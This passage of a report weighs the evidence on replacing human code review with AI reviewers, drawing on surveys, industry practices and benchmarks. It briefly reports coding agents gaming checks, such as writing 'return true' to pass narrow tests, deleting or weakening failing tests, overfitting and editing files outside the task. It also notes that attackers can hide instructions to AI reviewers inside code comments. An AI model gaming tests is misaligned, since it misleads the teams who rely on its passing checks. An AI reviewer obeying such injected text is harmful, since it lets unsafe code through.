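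With 322 answers, the 71% has a margin of error of about five points either way. The low response rate is a bigger problem, since people who were frustrated with review had more reason to answer. Respondents also had to remember how they worked before AI tools arrived. The study's interviews and survey disagree on some points. Interviewees, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads, described more repeated mistakes and more authors who ignored their comments, while survey respondents reported fewer of both.

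A smaller survey covers more companies. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) summarizes a LeadDev report on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. The report's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review tools and benefits if human review looks overloaded. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written.

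In these organizations, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. "Manual review" can therefore mean much less than reading and understanding a patch.

### The case for removing the human reviewer

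In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. The paper presents no new data and makes its argument in three steps.

The argument starts with the claim that agents can serve every purpose of review. Teams review code to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes. An agent can examine a patch alongside the whole file, its history and the test suite, then write a fix and run it. It can also explain the change to anyone at any time.

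Monperrus next argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing errors that a person cannot see by reading them. The reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it. The approval makes the code seem safe, while the review queue grows as agents write code faster.

Finally, Monperrus considers cost, citing research at Google for an estimate that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. As AI reviewers improve, fewer defects remain that only a person would catch, but the person's time costs as much as before. Monperrus believes the cost already exceeds the benefit for routine changes.

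The second step is the most persuasive, and both surveys partly support it. But even if people miss most errors in agent-written code, agents may not catch them either. Monperrus supports the first step partly by citing the high share of SWE-bench tasks that agents resolve. Those scores measure how well agents write patches, not how well they judge them, and some wrong patches pass the benchmark.

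Some teams have already stopped requiring a person to read the code. A small team at StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, adopted the rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Willison, who had seen a demonstration, linked this approach to the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, named after factories that run with the lights off because robots don't need to see.

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains how the team checks its software. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, recounts that ordinary tests failed early on because agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to satisfy a narrow test. The team now uses scenarios, which are complete user stories that it often stores outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't rewrite them. A language model judges whether each run through a scenario would probably satisfy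 the user. The team's main measure is the share of runs that do:

`satisfaction = runs likely to satisfy the user / all observed runs`

To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working copies of services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. The copies also let the team simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

Hiding the scenarios from the agents helps prevent cheating, since hiding the tests nearly eliminated it in ImpossibleBench. But agents that keep revising their code in response to the results can still overfit, as the students in the program-repair experiment did. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If 995 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user and the other five reveal a customer's password, satisfaction is still 99.5%. McCarthy reports no defect rate that would show how well the method works.

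OpenAI describes a similar experiment in more detail in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which reports that a team built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged pull requests. Human review is optional. The agent reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they request no further changes.

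The team's output helps explain why it made human review optional. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. To review all of it, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day.

### What replaces the reader

The three proposals rely on different checks.

| Proposal | Checks before merging | After merging | What people still do |
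|---|---|---|---|
| Monperrus | Independent AI reviewers, tests, security scans | Monitoring of the software in use | Approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code |
| StrongDM | Scenarios outside the codebase, judged by a model | Not described | Steer the agents with specifications and scenarios |
| OpenAI's team | AI reviews, fixed design rules, trials of the running program | Quick corrections and regular cleanup by agents | Set priorities, define acceptance criteria, check outcomes |

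OpenAI's team turned some of its design preferences into automated rules. For example, each part of the program has fixed layers, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Agents can also open the program in a browser, record a video of a bug, and read logs and performance figures, which gives an AI reviewer more evidence than the text of a patch.

Despite the rules, engineers at first spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down their principles and had agents look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the design of a system written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

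The team also lets changes through with few obstacles because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." This is reasonable for an internal product with hundreds of users. If monitoring reveals a fault within minutes, a team can repair it or roll back. But restoring the old code does not recover leaked data or money sent to the wrong account. Monitoring can also miss a fault, such as a bug that slightly miscalculates an invoice.

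### Accountability

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* takes nearly the opposite position from StrongDM. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends that every AI-generated change have a human owner who reviews and understands it before approving it. It says an AI reviewer's approval does not replace the owner's. The advice also covers tests, because an agent may delete a failing test or weaken it until it passes. Defra, the British government's environment department, likewise calls human review essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical code.

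Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, adopted a milder rule. In August 2026 its developers chose among eight proposals, including a ban on AI-assisted contributions. The winning text, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors are expected to understand, review and test what the tools produce, and are responsible for it. Developers preferred this text to the ban by 287 votes to 115.

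Newman and colleagues list Debian among the organizations that require human review of every pull request. Debian's resolution is less strict, since contributors are asked to review their own AI-assisted work but do not need another person to read it. StrongDM's method would still break the rule, because Debian rejects uploading AI-generated material without appropriate human review.

The accountability argument is that someone must answer for what software does, and a model can't. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach reverses how responsibility is usually assigned and that existing regulation is not prepared for it. The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and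 14% named the person who approved it.

Engineers can be accountable for code they have not read, as they already are when their programs include libraries they have never read. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without requesting review must have a person check their work until their record improves.

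That system assigns responsibility after something has gone wrong. OWASP's rule is meant to give the responsible person a chance to prevent the problem, which works only if that person understands the change. If reviewers check only that the tests passed, their signatures identify whom to blame but add little protection. Gill's alternative depends on tracing defects back to the changes that caused them, and only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations tracked defects that reached production.

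### How many bugs AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measure whether AI can take over the search for defects. They built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Its public part has 1,000 pull requests, each containing one known bug, from 98 projects. Human reviewers had spotted the bug before the merge in half of the pull requests, and someone reported it later in the other half.

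An AI reviewer received each pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and returned a list of comments in order of importance. Three language models then judged whether any comment described the known bug. The table gives averages over the two halves.

| Reviewer model | Bug in the first comment | Bug in the first five | Average number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 |
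| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, at about $3 per review. Among the bugs that human reviewers had missed, it found 64.2%. The rate rose by 24 points in five months as models improved. However, much of Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 comes from writing longer lists of comments. The lead is about three points when only the first comment is counted.

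The longer lists may also contain more false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request, and CRBugBench checks only whether one of them matches the known bug, so the others could be valuable, trivial or wrong. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier benchmark, describes how agents that try to find everything produce noisy comments, while more selective ones risk missing serious defects.

Yang and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on 800 pull requests from two very large codebases at one company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. The changed lines alone were enough to spot the bug in 46.1% of the public tasks but only 22.8% of the company tasks. The rest required knowledge of other files, the project or the program's runtime behavior. Even the best reviewer used less than a tenth of its steps to run code. Some agents also treated misleading descriptions or comments that came with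 the change as true.

Other benchmarks give lower figures. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced SWE-bench issues back to the pull requests that had introduced the bugs. The strongest systems found about a third of the bugs, and the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. All of these bugs had stayed in the code until someone filed an issue, so the closest comparison is Opus 5's 64.2%. Differences in models, instructions and bugs could each explain part of the gap. The share of bugs that AI reviewers catch therefore means little without the name of the system and the kind of bug.

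### Accepting or rejecting a patch

An AI reviewer that replaces a person has to decide which patches to merge as well as comment on them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this on 90 agent-written Django patches that had all passed SWE-bench's tests. They used the stronger SWE-ABS tests to label each patch correct or wrong, then corrected 11 of the labels by hand and with language models. The final set had 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

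Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the repository and run code but had no internet access. The researchers told them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered, not for style.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
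|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

Opus at high effort rejected few correct patches but accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 patches pass a project's tests and 167 are wrong, about the share that SWE-ABS rejects among passing Django patches. Opus would accept about 785 correct patches and 76 wrong ones. This would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%, for about 12 cents per review.

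Opus would reject 139 patches, about two-thirds of them correctly. A team could have people review only those patches, which would cut their reading by 86%, but nobody would then check the 76 wrong patches that Opus had approved.

The true error rate may be lower, because the stronger tests sometimes check for behavior the issue does not require. A language model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behavior for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the issue did not require it for 32, and a maintainer might have accepted some of those. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before code is merged, although their finding that no setting is a strong gate is unfavorable to such tools.

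Monperrus proposes requiring several AI reviewers to agree. If two reviewers each accepted 45% of wrong patches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only about 20% of them. But their mistakes may not be independent. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time, it never changed its verdict, whereas independent verdicts would have differed on about five of the 11 wrong patches in that group. Asking the same model again therefore seems to add little.

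Using different models may help more, but models from one family can miss the same errors. Shen and colleagues mistakenly left three patches out of the sample, two of which were wrong according to the corrected labels. When the three Claude models later reviewed them, every model accepted both wrong patches at every effort setting. Models from different companies might disagree more often, but this experiment did not test that.

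AI reviewers do much better when the fault is blatant. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer caught almost all the cheats. Code that returns memorized answers is easier to detect than a missed case in a patch written in good faith. Someone trying to get bad code accepted can also hide instructions to the reviewer in a comment or other text, and Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defense against this exists.

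### Whether a model is lenient with its own code

Nearly half of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations had agents review code the same agents had written, so it matters whether a model favors its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and then rated them from 0 to 10 for correctness. They rated their own patches higher than identical patches attributed to other models. The experiment imitates a developer asking an agent to check its work before merging.

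A model may favor its own code simply because of the code's surface style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions to short Python problems without being told who had written them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Haiku's solution about 64% of the time. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description inside the code, Haiku chose that one 84% of the time. After the researchers standardized the surface style, no significant self-preference remained.

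*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no detectable leniency in a different task. Models wrote text that broke a checkable rule, such as a length limit, and then decided whether to accept an edit that fixed it. They rejected good edits to their own drafts about as often as a fresh model did. Checking a clear rule may leave less room for favoritism than judging whether a patch is correct.

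Together, these results suggest giving the review to a new session that isn't told who wrote the code. This takes little effort and removes one possible source of bias. But if a model wrote a bug because it misunderstood the issue, a new session of the same model may misunderstand it the same way. The reviewer may also rely on memory of the official fix. In Shen's experiment, reviews that did so accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews, although harder patches could explain the difference.

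### What human reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues report that people caught 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench, but this figure doesn't measure human skill because they built the benchmark so that half its bugs were ones reviewers had found. Their estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% also depends on this split, since it averages 100% for the half that people found and 64.2% for the half they missed.

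The benchmark shows that many bugs get past human review and that an AI reviewer could have caught a majority of them. People did relatively well on maintainability, while agents did better on severe bugs and reliability. Part of this difference may come from how bugs are recorded. Users may never report minor flaws, so the bugs found after a merge are probably more severe than those that reviewers caught.

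The older evidence on human review is mixed. Monperrus cites a 2015 study at Microsoft, "Code reviews do not find bugs", which found reviews more valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Yang and colleagues cite research that links greater participation in review with fewer defects after release. This is only a correlation, and teams that participate more in review may also test more carefully.

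People also reject good patches, as METR's 68% baseline showed. Opus accepted 94% of the correct patches in Shen's experiment, but the two rates are not directly comparable because only METR's maintainers could reject a patch for poor style. A fair comparison would give people and models the same patches and instructions, which neither study did.

A person working with an AI assistant may miss problems that either would catch alone. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They did not finish faster or feel more confident. The AI's comments drew their attention to particular parts of the code.

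### Reading every line and approving a change

The dispute is narrower than it looks because "human review" covers several jobs: reading the code for mistakes, deciding whether the project wants the change, judging whether the design is sound, and assessing how much harm a mistake could do. Monperrus wants agents to take over most of the reading but would keep people for new architecture and high-risk changes. OpenAI's engineers decide what to build and what counts as success. Newman's respondents say they now pay more attention to similar concerns.

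Reading every line is the job that least justifies a person's time. The work grows with the amount of code, and AI reviewers can already do part of it for cents or a few dollars. The other jobs depend on knowledge that may not be in the repository, such as what customers have asked for or what the team plans to build next year. In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison lists solving the right problem and leaving room for later changes as marks of good code. An agent can help with both, but someone first has to decide what the right problem is.

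How closely a reviewer should read can depend on the change. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) suggests considering how much damage a failure would cause, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. A prototype with no users may need only tests. Gill would send changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer responsible for that area.

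Such a system works only if the team can tell which changes are risky, but 68% of LeadDev's respondents said their reviewers did not consistently know which ones needed closer scrutiny. Reviewers cannot rely on a change's description to judge its risk. OWASP warns that agents often edit files outside the task and that reviewers who focus on the request overlook those edits, so it advises reviewers to check every changed file.

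People may also find it harder to judge design if they stop reading code. One of Newman's interviewees was reluctant to automate review because they considered it the main way to understand what was happening in the product. Among respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, and 38% disagreed. Monperrus recognizes part of this problem and suggests pair programming and mentoring as other ways to share knowledge.

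Some risks are visible only in the code. Any reviewer would have approved the purpose of the Java import feature described earlier, but one line of its code made it unsafe. A person who approved only the intent and design would have missed that line, unless the plan had flagged file uploads as a security risk and required a code review by a person or specialized AI reviewer who knew what to look for.
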